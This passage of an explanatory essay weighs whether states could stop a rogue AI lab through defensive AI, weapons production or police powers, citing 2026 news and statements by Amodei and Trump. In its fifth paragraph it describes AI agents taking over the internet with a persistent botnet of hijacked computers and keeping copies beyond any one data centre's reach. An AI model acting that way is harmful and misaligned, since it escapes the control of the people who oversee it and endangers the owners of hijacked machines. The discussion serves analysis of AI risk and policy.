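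Surprise would favor an attacker even if the defender had an equal model. A lab could secretly collect software flaws for months and use them all in one night, while the defender would start searching for them the next morning. Even a perfect fix would then protect only the machines that had installed it. Delays would also do more harm because AI thinks faster than people. Forethought calculates that a system working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 30 days of human thinking in one day. If officials took a day to approve each defensive step, an attacker's AI running at that speed could do a month of human thinking between steps.

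A rogue lab could also have a head start in physical weapons. A rival's model might design an interceptor as quickly as the lab's AI designed a drone, but factories would need time to build either. If the lab had made 1,000 drones a day for 100 days before the state noticed, a state that then made interceptors at the same rate would stay 100,000 behind. In that situation, existing armed forces would matter more than a better model.

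### Whether police powers make up the difference

A state can arrest people, cut off electricity and send police into data centres, possibly without any AI. On this view, it can stop a rogue lab from running its model without having a matching one. President Trump made a loose version of this claim in September 2026, when he rejected calls for new rules and wrote that his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). There is some evidence for this. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) notes that the government obtained a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Anthropic complied.

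Anthropic's compliance is also the main weakness of the example, because a rogue lab would resist. Its lawyers could seek the emergency court orders that Rozenshtein expects any company to seek, and could cite a federal judge's earlier finding that the government retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. If the government had little proof of a plot, a judge might reasonably suspend its action for days or weeks. Good evidence would shorten that delay, and a competitor's AI could help investigators find such evidence.

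Police powers are also less useful once the AI no longer depends on places the police can reach. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He is an interested party who was arguing for slower development, and he was describing agents that nobody had told to attack. But leaders who controlled such agents could order them to do the same, and cutting the power to one data centre would not remove copies running elsewhere. The state would then need AI good enough to find and remove those copies.

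The view is therefore most convincing early on, while the plotters still need employees, buildings and a bank account. But officials must then recognise the attempt while it still looks like ordinary business, and be willing to act on warnings from the lab's competitors. Amodei, Altman and Musk publicly called for a coordinated slowdown in September, and Trump replied that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX".
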